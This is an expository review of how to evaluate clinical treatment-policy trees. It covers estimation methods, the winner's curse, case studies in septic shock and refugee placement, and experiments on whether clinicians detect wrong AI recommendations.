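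A randomized trial of refugee matching allows a rare comparison between predicted and actual gains. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,000 cases, each a person or family. The Swiss authorities had randomly assigned each case either to the canton an algorithm recommended or to one drawn by a procedure resembling existing practice. Three years after placement, employment was 4.6 percentage points higher with the algorithm, whereas an earlier model-based evaluation on Swiss records had predicted a gain of 11 points.

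That earlier evaluation covered a different policy, which used more information about each refugee and had fewer restrictions on where people could go, so the shortfall may not be due to the winner's curse. For the policy tested in the trial, the models predicted a gain of 3.0 percentage points in the share of months employed among people placed in 2022 and 2023, and the trial found 3.9. The models also predicted a gain for people placed in 2020 and 2021, but the trial found no clear effect, which the researchers attribute to the pandemic. They had not planned to compare the two periods, and the close match comes from the period with the better results.

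Medical records suit model-based evaluation less well than the American refugee data do. Officers placed refugees in ways unrelated to their expected employment, after accounting for a few recorded characteristics. Doctors' choices depend on the outcomes they expect, and the search for the best tree will favor the leaves where this confounding makes a treatment look best.

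## How should a policy's benefit be estimated from existing data?

The main alternative to model-based evaluation uses the actual outcomes of past patients who happened to receive the recommended treatment, weighted to represent everyone.

### Weighting the patients who received the recommended treatment

Inverse propensity weighting estimates the value of a fixed policy from these patients alone:

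V_IPW = (1/n) × Σ M × Y / e

Here n is the number of patients, Y is the outcome (1 for a death), and e is the patient's propensity score for the treatment received. M is 1 if the patient received the treatment the policy recommends, and 0 otherwise.

The doubly robust version averages each patient's doubly robust score under the recommended treatment. Xi, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, give a formula equivalent to

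V_DR = (1/n) × Σ [ μ + M × (Y − μ) / e ]

where μ is the outcome that a model predicts for the patient under the recommended treatment.

Suppose a trial assigned drug A or B by coin toss to 100 severely ill and 100 mildly ill patients. The policy recommends B for the severely ill and A for the mildly ill. By chance, 60 of the severely ill patients received B, and 24 of those 60 died. Of the 50 mildly ill patients who received A, 5 died.

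| | Severely ill (B recommended) | Mildly ill (A recommended) | Estimated mortality under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 24 × 2 = 48 deaths | 5 × 2 = 10 deaths | 58/200 = 29.0% |
| Outcome model alone (predicts 0.38 and 0.10) | 38 deaths | 10 deaths | 48/200 = 24.0% |
| Doubly robust | 38 + 2 × (24 − 22.8) = 40.4 deaths | 10 + 2 × (5 − 5) = 10 deaths | 50.4/200 = 25.2% |

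The observed death rates were 40 percent among the severely ill on B and 10 percent among the mildly ill on A, which average 25 percent. Inverse propensity weighting gives too high a figure because the coin put 60 severely ill patients on B instead of the expected 50, and the weights count those 60 as 120 people. The doubly robust estimate uses the weights only to correct the model's errors, so the imbalance affects it much less.

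### When the estimates are unbiased, and why they are imprecise

According to Bastani and colleagues, inverse propensity weighting is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if the analyst knows the propensity scores and the policy does not depend on the data used to evaluate it. A randomized trial meets the first condition, and setting aside some patients for the evaluation meets the second. The doubly robust version keeps this guarantee, and its estimates usually vary less if the outcome model is reasonably accurate.

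With medical records, both methods need overlap and a record of every common cause of treatment and outcome. The analyst also has to estimate the propensity scores, and inverse propensity weighting then depends entirely on the propensity model because it has no outcome model to compensate for errors in the scores.

Even an unbiased estimate can be too imprecise to use. The table below assumes 2,000 patients who each have a 25 percent risk of death under the recommended treatment.

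| Chance of having received the recommended treatment | Patients who received it | 95% interval, inverse propensity weighting | 95% interval, doubly robust with a perfect outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | ± 2.9 points | ± 2.7 points |
| 10% | 200 | ± 6.8 points | ± 6.0 points |
| 2% | 40 | ± 15.5 points | ± 13.4 points |

Even a perfect outcome model narrows the intervals only a little, because it predicts each patient's risk, and which patients die still depends partly on chance. The intervals are widest for policies that recommend treatments doctors rarely used, which are also the policies that could change care most. The true gain is also often small. *A Comprehensive Framework for the Evaluation of Individual Treatment Rules* (2022) notes that treatment rules often recommend what doctors would have done anyway, which limits their effect on the whole population.

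### Honest evaluation

An honest evaluation estimates a policy's value on patients who played no part in building it. Splitting the records in half, as in the balloon and spleen studies, leaves only half the data for each step. Cross-fitting uses every patient for both purposes:

1. Divide the patients into five groups.
2. Set one group aside, and fit the propensity model, the outcome models and the tree to the other four.
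3. Apply that tree to the group set aside, and calculate the patients' doubly robust scores under the treatments it recommends.
4. Repeat this for each group and average all the scores.

Step 2 has to include the tree. Cross-fitting only the scoring models, as many analysts do, leaves the winner's curse in place.

Cross-fitting produces five trees, each fitted to 80 percent of the patients, and the published tree is not one of them. *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that cross-fitting estimates the average value of the rules fitted in the separate rounds, here the five trees. That average is a good guide to the published tree's value if the five trees are similar. If they differ, it is better understood as a measure of how well the fitting procedure works on data of this size.

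### A tree for septic shock

In septic shock, an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, and may add vasopressin or epinephrine. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, compared these options in MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care records. Of 3,035 patients, they excluded 620 whose propensity score for some option was below 0.01 or above 0.99. In the first three hours of shock, 1,394 of the remaining 2,415 patients received norepinephrine alone, 683 received norepinephrine and vasopressin, and 338 received epinephrine, with or without vasopressin. The outcome was death in the hospital within 14 days.

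The researchers used the policytree package to fit a tree of depth 2 to doubly robust scores. The tree first splits patients by their highest dose of blood-pressure drugs in the six hours before shock, expressed as the equivalent dose of norepinephrine.

| Earlier dose (µg/kg/min) | Second split | Recommendation | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 or less | Age 60 or younger | Norepinephrine alone | 401 |
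| 0.16 or less | Older than 60 | Add epinephrine | 792 |
| More than 0.16 | Mean blood pressure 57 or lower | Add vasopressin | 440 |
| More than 0.16 | Mean blood pressure above 57 | Add epinephrine | 782 |

The tree recommends epinephrine for 65 percent of patients, but doctors gave it to 14 percent. Zhang and colleagues estimated the tree's value both on the patients used to fit it and by fivefold cross-fitting. They also estimated what mortality would have been if every patient had received the same option.

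| Policy | Estimated mortality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choices | 47.3% | 40.7 to 56.8% |
| Norepinephrine alone for everyone | 46.7% | 43.5 to 54.9% |
| Vasopressin added for everyone | 48.3% | 41.9 to 51.5% |
| Epinephrine added for everyone | 37.0% | 29.4 to 47.6% |
| Tree, on the patients used to fit it | 27.9% | 18.7 to 32.3% |
| Tree, honest estimate | 37.9% | Not estimated |

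On its own training patients, the tree seems to cut mortality by 19 percentage points compared with the doctors' choices. The honest estimate, from patients not used to build the tree, is 9 points, so about half of the apparent benefit came from evaluating the tree on its training data. The training interval for mortality under the tree ends at 32.3 percent, well below the honest mortality estimate. Such an interval is unreliable when the same data were used to choose the tree.

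Giving everyone epinephrine has an estimated mortality of 37.0 percent, slightly lower than the tree's 37.9. Dividing patients into four subgroups therefore gave no improvement over treating everyone, and the tree's benefit reflects the estimated average effect of epinephrine. Zhang and colleagues write in their discussion that epinephrine for everyone "underperformed" the doctors' choices, but its estimated mortality was lower than the doctors'.

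The study's estimate of a 47.3 percent death rate under the doctors' choices is also uncertain. Estimating this rate should not require weights for treatment, because the patients' outcomes under those choices are already known. The unadjusted death rates in the three groups average about 43.5 percent, nearly 4 points lower. The study also reweighted for patients who left the hospital early, for example by transfer, which may explain part of the difference. Compared with 43.5 percent, the tree's honest benefit would be 5.6 points.

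The tree was also unstable. When the researchers refitted it on 2,000 random resamples of the patients, the most common variable for the first split was used there in only about 20 percent of the resamples. The tree's advice to give epinephrine to older patients conflicts with what doctors know about the drug's safety. The researchers cite a meta-analysis of trials in which epinephrine had the highest rate of heart attacks in its drug class.

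Honest evaluation doesn't remove confounding, so the apparent benefit of epinephrine is uncertain as well. Immortal-time bias also makes the added drugs look better. When the researchers started follow-up at the end of the three-hour window, the estimated fall in mortality from epinephrine shrank from 9.7 to 8.7 percentage points, and the interval included zero. In a randomized trial they cite, mortality was 40 percent with epinephrine and 34 percent with norepinephrine plus dobutamine, a difference that was not statistically significant.

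Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis in eICU-CRD, a database from many hospitals. After the same exclusions, it had 568 patients, 71 of them on epinephrine. The estimated overall effect of epinephrine reversed, from 9.7 points lower mortality to 0.7 points higher, with an interval from 26 points lower to 28 points higher. In patients on a low dose of blood-pressure drugs, the researchers' preselected main test, estimates from both databases suggested a benefit, but the eICU-CRD interval ran from 48 points lower mortality to 9 points higher.

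The researchers call the tree a summary of how effects varied in the data and "not a decision rule". They also report the drop from the training estimate to the honest one, which many studies of policy trees omit.

### The best single treatment as a benchmark

Studies of policy trees usually compare the tree with current practice. If one treatment is better for nearly everyone and doctors underuse it, any tree that recommends it often will beat current practice, even if its splits are meaningless. Xi and colleagues therefore measure the gain from tailoring against the better of two simple policies, treating everyone and treating no one:

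gain from tailoring = V(tree) − max[ V(treat all), V(treat none) ]

This version assumes that higher values are better, as with survival. For mortality, the gain is the lowest mortality under any single treatment minus the mortality under the tree. In the septic-shock study, the gain is 37.0 − 37.9, or −0.9 points.

This benchmark is also slightly optimistic, because choosing the single treatment with the best estimate creates a winner's curse. This bias should be much smaller than for a tree, since the researchers chose from only three single treatments but from an enormous number of possible trees.

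Xi and colleagues simulated 200 randomized trials in each of three settings. The average gain from tailoring was essentially zero when the treatment effect did not depend on patients' characteristics, 1.7 percentage points when the effect varied mildly, and 5.6 points when the treatment helped some patients and harmed others.

A tailored rule may not be useful even when patients respond differently to a treatment. Xi and colleagues analyzed 1,578 patients from ACTG 175, a randomized trial that compared one HIV drug with combinations of two. A statistical test found that the treatment effect varied with patients' characteristics (p = 0.002). Yet a model that ranked patients by predicted benefit did only slightly better than chance, and the best rule based on it gave combination therapy to nearly everyone. A tree that recommended combinations for most of these patients would have looked good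 compared with a policy of one drug for all, but its splits would not have contributed to that advantage.

### Intervals that allow for the search

If researchers fix the tree before evaluating it on new patients, an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval for its value is valid, apart from any confounding. With cross-fitting, the right interval is less obvious. Zhang and colleagues gave none for their tree because resampling patients while keeping the tree fixed would ignore the search for the tree and make the interval too narrow. They write that refitting the tree in every resample would not give a valid standard error either, because the tree changes each time.

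Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, make the allowance while choosing the policy. They start with an estimated benefit and a standard error for every candidate policy, and calculate a lower bound for each:

lower bound = estimated benefit − q × standard error

The multiplier q is large enough for all the bounds to hold at once with 95 percent confidence. The policy with the highest lower bound is then chosen, and that bound is reported. Because the bounds hold for every candidate at once, they hold for the chosen policy, whatever the reason for choosing it.

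Suppose one of 20 candidate trees has an estimated benefit of 8 points with a standard error of 4, and another has an estimated benefit of 5 points with a standard error of 1.5. The multiplier q would be 1.64 for a single policy, but it is 2.80 for 20 policies with independent errors. The lower bounds are 8 − 11.2 = −3.2 points and 5 − 4.2 = 0.8 points, so the method chooses the second tree, whose estimated benefit is smaller but more reliable, and reports a gain of at least 0.8 points. With 1,000 independent candidates, q would be about 3.9, and neither tree would have a positive bound. Real trees share patients and often resemble each other, so their errors are correlated and q is smaller.

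Chernozhukov and colleagues use the method to divide a budget among social programs, based on results from randomized trials. With medical records, the bound would be valid only if the estimates were free of hidden confounding, because q covers chance errors but not confounding.

Researchers should also state which policy a confidence interval describes. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) derives an interval for the value of the best possible policy. A fitted tree may perform much worse than that policy, so the interval may not contain the tree's value.

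### Testing the tree in another hospital

A test in a second hospital can show whether a tree depends on quirks of the first hospital's patients or records. Researchers should finish the tree before looking at the second hospital's outcomes, then estimate its value from those outcomes with scoring models fitted to that hospital's records. They should also estimate the value of each single treatment there, since the best one may differ between hospitals.

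The second hospital must have measured the tree's inputs. The heart-valve tree failed this condition, because its second hospital had no CT measurements.

The new records must also contain the factors that influenced doctors' choices, even those the tree does not use. The septic-shock tree uses only drug dose, age and blood pressure, but the scoring models behind it also adjust for whether a patient was on a ventilator. MIMIC-IV lists 88 percent of patients on norepinephrine alone as ventilated, while eICU-CRD lists 25 percent. Zhang and colleagues warn that eICU-CRD recorded ventilation less completely. The reversed effect could therefore come from worse adjustment, different patients or chance, and they do not choose between explanations.

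The second hospital also needs enough patients who received the treatments the tree recommends. eICU-CRD had 71 patients on epinephrine, too few to confirm or refute a benefit of 10 points.

Agreement between estimates from two hospitals is stronger evidence if their doctors chose treatments differently. If both hospitals reserved a drug for patients who looked likely to survive, both sets of records would make the drug look more effective than it is.

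### Why agreement with the tree does not measure benefit

Instead of using these estimators, some studies compare patients whose treatment matched the policy with patients whose treatment did not. According to Zhang and colleagues, the OVISS study, which learned a rule for starting vasopressin, reported lower mortality among patients whose care had followed the rule. Such a difference may have nothing to do with the rule unless the analysis adjusts for why doctors chose each treatment.

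Suppose drugs A and B are equally effective, and a policy recommends A for all of 1,000 patients. Doctors preferred A for mild cases.

| | Received A (matches the policy) | Received B (does not match) |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 40 of 400 died (10%) | 10 of 100 died (10%) |
| Severely ill | 50 of 100 died (50%) | 200 of 400 died (50%) |
| All patients | 90 of 500 died (18%) | 210 of 500 died (42%) |

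Mortality is less than half as high among patients whose treatment matched the policy, although following it would not save anyone.

The same table shows the problem with the sensitivity figures in the imatinib and heart-valve studies. Of the 300 patients who died, 210 received B. The policy would have given them A instead, so its sensitivity is 70 percent, but all 210 would still have died.

Adjusting for differences between the groups makes the comparison fairer, but the result is still easy to misread. *Dimension-reduced outcome-weighted learning for estimating individualized treatment regimes in observational studies* (2026) tests a rule for deciding which intensive-care patients with sepsis should have an ultrasound scan of the heart, using data on 6,361 patients. The researchers learned the rule from 1,000 patients, then compared 28-day survival among the other 5,361 between those whose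 care matched the rule and those whose care did not. Over 100 repetitions, the average difference was 6.7 percentage points for the learned rule and 3.7 points for a policy of scanning everyone.

If adjustment has made the groups comparable, the rule saves 1.5 more patients in 100 than scanning everyone, which is half of the 3.0-point gap between them on this measure. The measure is the difference in survival rate between a policy and its exact opposite, which scans only the patients the policy would not. The two survival rates add up to the same total for every policy, because each patient gets one option under the policy and the other under its opposite. A policy's survival rate is therefore half of that total plus half of the measured difference, so the gap in survival between two policies is half their gap on the measure.

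High agreement between a tree and doctors is not evidence that the tree would improve care, because a tree that matched every past decision would have the same value as current care.

### Evaluating a policy on data from a randomized trial

A tree learned from records can be tested on patients from a past randomized trial, where the propensity scores are known and there is no hidden confounding. The trial must have compared the treatments the tree chooses between and measured the variables the tree uses.

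*Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (Imai and Li, 2019) uses trial data to compare a rule with a policy that treats the same proportion of patients at random, and calls the difference in outcomes the population average prescriptive effect. Suppose treating everyone would prevent 4 deaths per 100 patients. Treating a random 60 percent would then prevent 2.4. If a rule that treats 60 percent prevents 3.4, its prescriptive effect is 1.0, so it is better than chance at finding the patients who benefit. But it prevents fewer deaths than treating everyone, so a positive prescriptive effect matters most when the treatment is scarce, costly or harmful to some patients. The paper also shows how to calculate the estimate's uncertainty when researchers use cross-validation to learn and evaluate the rule on the same trial.

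Another approach evaluates a ranking of patients instead of a fixed rule. Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, rank patients by the benefit a model predicts for them. For each fraction of patients at the top of the ranking, they calculate the average treatment effect in that group minus the average effect in all patients. If a drug prevents 10 deaths per 100 in the top fifth and 4 per 100 overall, the difference at 20 percent is 6 per 100. Plotting the differences for all fractions gives the targeting operator characteristic curve, and a weighted average of its height is a rank-weighted average treatment effect. A useless ranking has a flat curve at zero. In a Canadian trial of a healthy-food subsidy, described in *Causal Forests in Practice*, the curve was fairly flat and its wide intervals included zero.

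Trial data don't prevent the winner's curse if researchers learn and evaluate a rule on the same patients. *Application of causal forests to randomised controlled trial data* (Van Vogt, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed VANISH, a trial that randomly assigned 408 patients with septic shock in England to early vasopressin or norepinephrine. Mortality at 28 days was 30.9 percent with vasopressin and 27.5 percent with norepinephrine, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers fitted a causal forest, which combines many trees that estimate treatment effects. The trees most often split first on blood potassium, at an average threshold of 4.68 mmol/L.

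| Blood potassium | Effect of vasopressin on survival, compared with norepinephrine | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4.68 or lower | +6.9 points | −3.2 to +16.9 |
| Above 4.68 | −25.7 points | −36.8 to −14.6 |

These results suggest a one-split tree that recommends vasopressin for patients with low potassium and norepinephrine for the others. Norepinephrine was the better single treatment in this trial, so the tree should be compared with giving norepinephrine to everyone. The 25.7-point difference adds nothing to the tree's benefit in that comparison, because patients with high potassium would receive norepinephrine either way. The whole gain comes from patients with low potassium, and the interval for their effect includes zero. The two subgroup effects and the overall result imply that about two-thirds of the patients had low potassium, so the estimated gain across all patients is about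 4.7 points.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow because, as Van Vogt and colleagues warn, they used the same patients to fit the forest and to estimate the subgroup effects. Their overall test gave only weak evidence that treatment effects vary (p = 0.124). They present the method as a way to generate hypotheses.

Researchers can avoid testing a ranking on the same patients used to learn it by dividing the trial. *Heterogeneity in Effects of Automated Results Feedback After Online Depression Screening* describes a trial analysis in which one forest learned a ranking from half of the participants and another estimated treatment effects in the other half. In a small trial, this leaves few patients for either step. *Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning* (Li and Imai, 2023) partly addresses this with confidence bands that hold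 for every cutoff in a ranking at once, so an analyst can use the test patients to choose the cutoff and still report a valid lower bound. The ranking itself must still come from other data.

Their motivating example is a trial of a synthetic estrogen for late-stage prostate cancer. Patients on the highest dose survived 0.3 months less on average than those on placebo, and many researchers have since searched the data for a subgroup that benefits. Without a correction, a search that tries enough cutoffs will probably find one.

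### Learning a policy whose benefit can be confirmed

An honest evaluation of a policy's benefit often gives a confidence interval that includes zero. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes accounting for this when learning the policy. The method considers both the policy's expected gain and its expected z-score, which is the estimated gain divided by its standard error. A z-score of about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

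The policy with the largest expected gain often has a low z-score. It recommends one treatment per patient, and few patients in the test data received that treatment, so its standard error is large. The inference-aware method can instead recommend a probability for each treatment. It starts from the probabilities in the existing data, then raises them for treatments that seem better and lowers them for treatments that seem worse. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to existing practice and makes a small, reliable improvement, mostly by avoiding bad treatments. Policies with larger expected gains have lower z-scores, so the analyst chooses a balance between the two before evaluating the policy on held-out patients.

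The researchers tested the method on a trial in which 680,000 pharmacy customers in the United States received one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or no message. They trained models on 474,667 people and used inverse propensity weighting to evaluate the policies on another 203,429.

- The ordinary policy picked the message with the best prediction for each person. The model predicted a 20 percent rise in vaccinations, but the held-out estimate was 3.5 percent and not statistically significant.
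- An inference-aware policy also had a held-out gain of about 3.5 percent, and this one was significant at the 95 percent level.
- A more cautious inference-aware policy had about half that gain and was significant at the 99 percent level.

Only about one in 22 people in the test set had received the message that the ordinary policy recommended, so the estimate of its benefit relied on roughly 9,000 people. The model overestimated the gains of the inference-aware policies too, so they still needed a held-out test, but they had the advantage that the test could detect a real gain.

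The method would be harder to use at the bedside, because "give drug A with a probability of 70 percent" is an odd instruction for a doctor, though it would suit a trial that randomizes treatment. The theory also assumes known propensity scores. With medical records, a hidden confounder could produce a false gain that passes the significance test.

Some datasets are too small to identify any reliable improvement. Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, allow an algorithm to give no answer when the data don't support a confident one. They define an improving policy as one that beats giving any single treatment to everyone, and it may make recommendations for only some patients. They prove that, under certain conditions, showing that such a policy exists takes fewer patients than finding one. A hospital with too few records to support a tree could therefore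 test whether an improving policy exists before deciding whether to collect more data, run a randomized trial or stop trying to tailor the treatment.

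## Does a readable tree help clinicians catch a wrong recommendation?

When a policy's predicted benefit is wrong, the doctor using the policy may be the last person able to notice. Supporters of policy trees argue that a readable model makes such errors easier to spot. Amram and colleagues write that people can inspect a tree "to identify and correct flaws in the model". Bokenkamp and colleagues make the same case for the balloon tree, arguing that doctors often can't trace a decision through a method that pools many trees, whereas a single tree lets clinicians "understand exactly how each factor is incorporated".

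### What a reader can and cannot see

A reader of the balloon tree can see every question, threshold and recommendation, so they can notice an implausible rule, advice that conflicts with a known danger, or a question that a surgeon couldn't answer at the bedside. Bokenkamp and colleagues checked for such unanswerable questions, and left the total volume of transfused blood out of the tree for this reason.

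The evidence behind a recommendation is much harder to see. Each leaf of the balloon tree shows how many training patients it contains, but not how many of them received a balloon. At the study's overall rate of 0.8 percent, a leaf of 500 patients would contain about four who did. A surgeon who has only the tree also wouldn't know that the database lacks the ultrasound result, the time of insertion and how long the balloon stayed inflated. The finished tree also doesn't show how many other trees the algorithm compared, or how much the winner's curse exaggerates its predicted benefit.

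Hidden confounding can also produce advice that looks sensible. In the earlier example where doctors acted on unrecorded ultrasound results, a tree would advise against the balloon for everyone. Any surgeon could follow that rule, and many would agree with it, but it would rest on a false estimate that the balloon raises mortality by 30 points.

### The balloon tree's odd splits

The balloon tree splits patients who arrived with no pulse and a collapsed lung by body mass index and pulse oximetry, which Bokenkamp and colleagues call "seemingly irrelevant". A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen from the pulsing of blood in a finger or ear, so it can't give a reliable reading for a patient without a pulse. Another split separates patients without a pulse by whether their systolic pressure is 68 or more, which is also hard to explain unless staff measured pulse and blood pressure at different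 times or a program filled in one of them.

The odd splits may come from how the researchers filled in missing values, a step called imputation, which they did with a machine-learning program. Suppose 100 patients arrive without a pulse. Staff weigh 60 of them, of whom 45 die, and have no time to weigh the other 40, of whom 39 die. The program fills in a body mass index between 26 and 28 for those 40, while the measured values range from 18 to 45. Most patients with an index between 26 and 28 would then be people staff had no time to weigh, nearly all of whom died. Body mass index would seem to matter, although a value in that range only marks the patients who died fastest.

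The odd splits support the claim that readers can spot flaws in a tree, but readers cannot diagnose the flaw from the tree alone. Bokenkamp and colleagues kept both splits in the published tree and say the two variables may have "an underlying significance we have yet to uncover".

A different kind of readable model did lead researchers to the cause of such a problem. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023), Chen, Tan and colleagues fitted a model that draws a separate risk curve for each variable to records of patients with pneumonia. The curve showed higher risk at a normal heart rate than at a rate of zero. This made the researchers suspicious, and when they checked the raw records, they found that 91 percent of patients had no recorded heart rate and that someone had entered these as zero, which earlier users of the data had not noticed. Most of those patients probably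 had normal heart rates that nobody wrote down. A doctor at the bedside might notice the odd curve too, but wouldn't have the raw records that explained it.

Values can also be missing when a doctor uses the tree. Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024), in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, surveyed 55 clinicians at French trauma centers about predicting severe bleeding when a value is missing. Almost all of the 23 who answered the relevant question said that knowing other patients' average hemoglobin would not affect their decision. Some wanted the model to mark imputed values clearly and show their uncertainty. Thirteen of 23 fully or almost trusted the decision tree, but the survey didn't test whether they could tell when it was wrong.

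### Choosing a tree that looks right

Clinicians can also review a tree before anyone uses it, when they have time to think. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) tested such a review on a model that predicts when a child can come off a ventilator. The model consisted of 46 short rules, each describing a subgroup of patients. Twenty-five clinicians judged whether each subgroup had a better or worse chance than average, typically in under 30 seconds per rule.

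The researchers then removed the three rules on which the clinicians and the data disagreed most. At a second hospital, the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, rose from 0.791 to 0.799. Digitale and colleagues consider this gain too small to matter clinically but see it as a sign that expert review can help a model work in new places.

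The review also showed how experts can go wrong. The most disputed rule described children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. Clinicians rated their chances of coming off it soon as good, but none of these children in the training data had succeeded. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misread the 12 hours as a sign that doctors were already preparing to remove the tube. But the success rate for such children was 20 percent in the test data and 40 percent at the second hospital, so the training data were misleading too.

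Expert review works best when doctors already know the answer. In an example that Digitale and colleagues retell, a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that they sent these patients straight to intensive care, which explained the low mortality. Researchers found the error because one of their models consisted of readable rules. Surgeons have no comparable knowledge of whether a balloon helps a patient with no measurable blood pressure, which is the question the tree is supposed to answer.

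Bokenkamp and colleagues evaluated their best-performing tree for "clinical integrity and logic". If they found a problem, they adjusted the data and repeated the procedure until they had a final tree. This can remove real errors, such as the use of a variable that clinicians wouldn't know in time, but it also makes the final tree's plausibility weak evidence in its favor. Suppose the records contained no information about whom the balloon helps, and one tree in four happened to match surgeons' views. Refitting until a tree passed would take four attempts on average, and the result would look as sensible as a correct tree.

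*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* notes that a plausible explanation can either reinforce or challenge a clinician's existing view. Researchers can interpret either outcome in the tree's favor. Bokenkamp and colleagues point out that their tree agrees with the usual indications for the balloon, while the spleen researchers took their tree's conflict with the guidelines as a sign that alternatives to surgery are viable. To guard against this, reviewers could write down, before seeing any tree, which rules they would reject. They could also judge trees without seeing the predicted benefits and publish the trees they rejected with their reasons.

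### Why dark leaves can mislead

The balloon tree uses color to show how strongly it recommends a treatment. Bokenkamp and colleagues explain that a dark leaf means a "very confident" recommendation and a pale one means the difference between the two options is less prominent. But confidence and the size of the difference are not the same, since a difference can be large because the treatment works or because few patients received it and some were lucky.

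| | Deaths on recommended treatment | Deaths on the other treatment | Estimated benefit | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 15 points | −8 to +38 |
| Leaf 2 | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 260 of 2,000 (13%) | 3 points | +1 to +5 |

In this invented example, leaf 1 would be much darker, although only leaf 2 has good evidence of a benefit. Because of the winner's curse, the least reliable leaves will often be the darkest.

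Telling clinicians how certain a system is can also affect their judgment. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, two of which gave clinicians this information. In one, it improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the system reported high certainty, possibly because they stopped checking.

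### Experiments with wrong advice

None of the experiments described here tested a policy tree, so the results show how clinicians respond to advice and explanations in general. In the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, the systems were mostly deep-learning models (26) or simulations controlled by the researchers (12). Only three studies concerned drug prescriptions, and only two studies took place in real clinical settings.

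The closest experiment to using a policy tree is an older one on treatment choice, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021). In it, 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a simulated recommendation. A third of the recommendations were wrong. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1).

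| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct, no explanation | 0.394 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong, with four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Wrong, with prescribing rules written by experts | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered scores, and the explanations did not reliably help clinicians reject it. Scores were significantly lower than with no advice only when the explanation listed four facts, and differences between the types of explanation were too small to rank them. The explanations most like a policy tree were prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia, but clinicians who saw these rules with a wrong recommendation scored slightly lower than clinicians without advice.

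Recent experiments suggest that clinicians can be suspicious of wrong advice and still follow it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians each reviewed 21 fictional cases, 11 of them with a wrong recommendation. They trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but accepted 50 percent of them. They also rejected 16 percent of the correct recommendations.

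Physicians may miss a wrong recommendation even when they see how their patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with 105 physicians who each saw 60 fictional patients. An AI system had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive, much as a tree's leaves separate patients who should benefit from those who should not. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered. The physicians saw each outcome immediately, but they treated 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others, and judged the drug more effective in the first group.

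In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians should have rated its effectiveness at 0 out of 100, but they gave it 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may reasonably rely on a system when they know nothing about a disease, and their experiment gave the physicians no reasons for the labels. But a policy tree would make learning from experience even harder. If doctors follow it, everyone in a leaf receives the same treatment, so doctors no longer see how similar patients do on the alternative.

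Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a simulated study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

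The evidence on explanations is mixed. In Jackson and colleagues' review, 13 studies measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Three studies found that explanations did more harm when the advice was wrong. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, several users noticed that the variables given as reasons seemed physiologically implausible. A surgeon might notice the balloon tree's split on body mass index in the same way.

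Unlike most of the explanations in these studies, a policy tree is the rule that produces the recommendation, so it can't misdescribe how the recommendation was made. It is also short enough for a hospital committee to examine in full before use. Neither advantage is evidence that the recommended treatment works.

### What a leaf should display

Researchers could put much of that evidence in the leaf. The table below shows that evidence for the largest leaf of the heart-valve tree, using the deaths at both hospitals.

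| | Deaths after surgery (recommended) | Deaths after catheter procedure | Difference in mortality with surgery (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford, where researchers built the tree | 1 of 47 (2%) | 5 of 49 (10%) | 8 points lower (20 lower to 3 higher) |
| St. Vincent's | 1 of 23 (4%) | 20 of 165 (12%) | 8 points lower (15 lower to 9 higher) |

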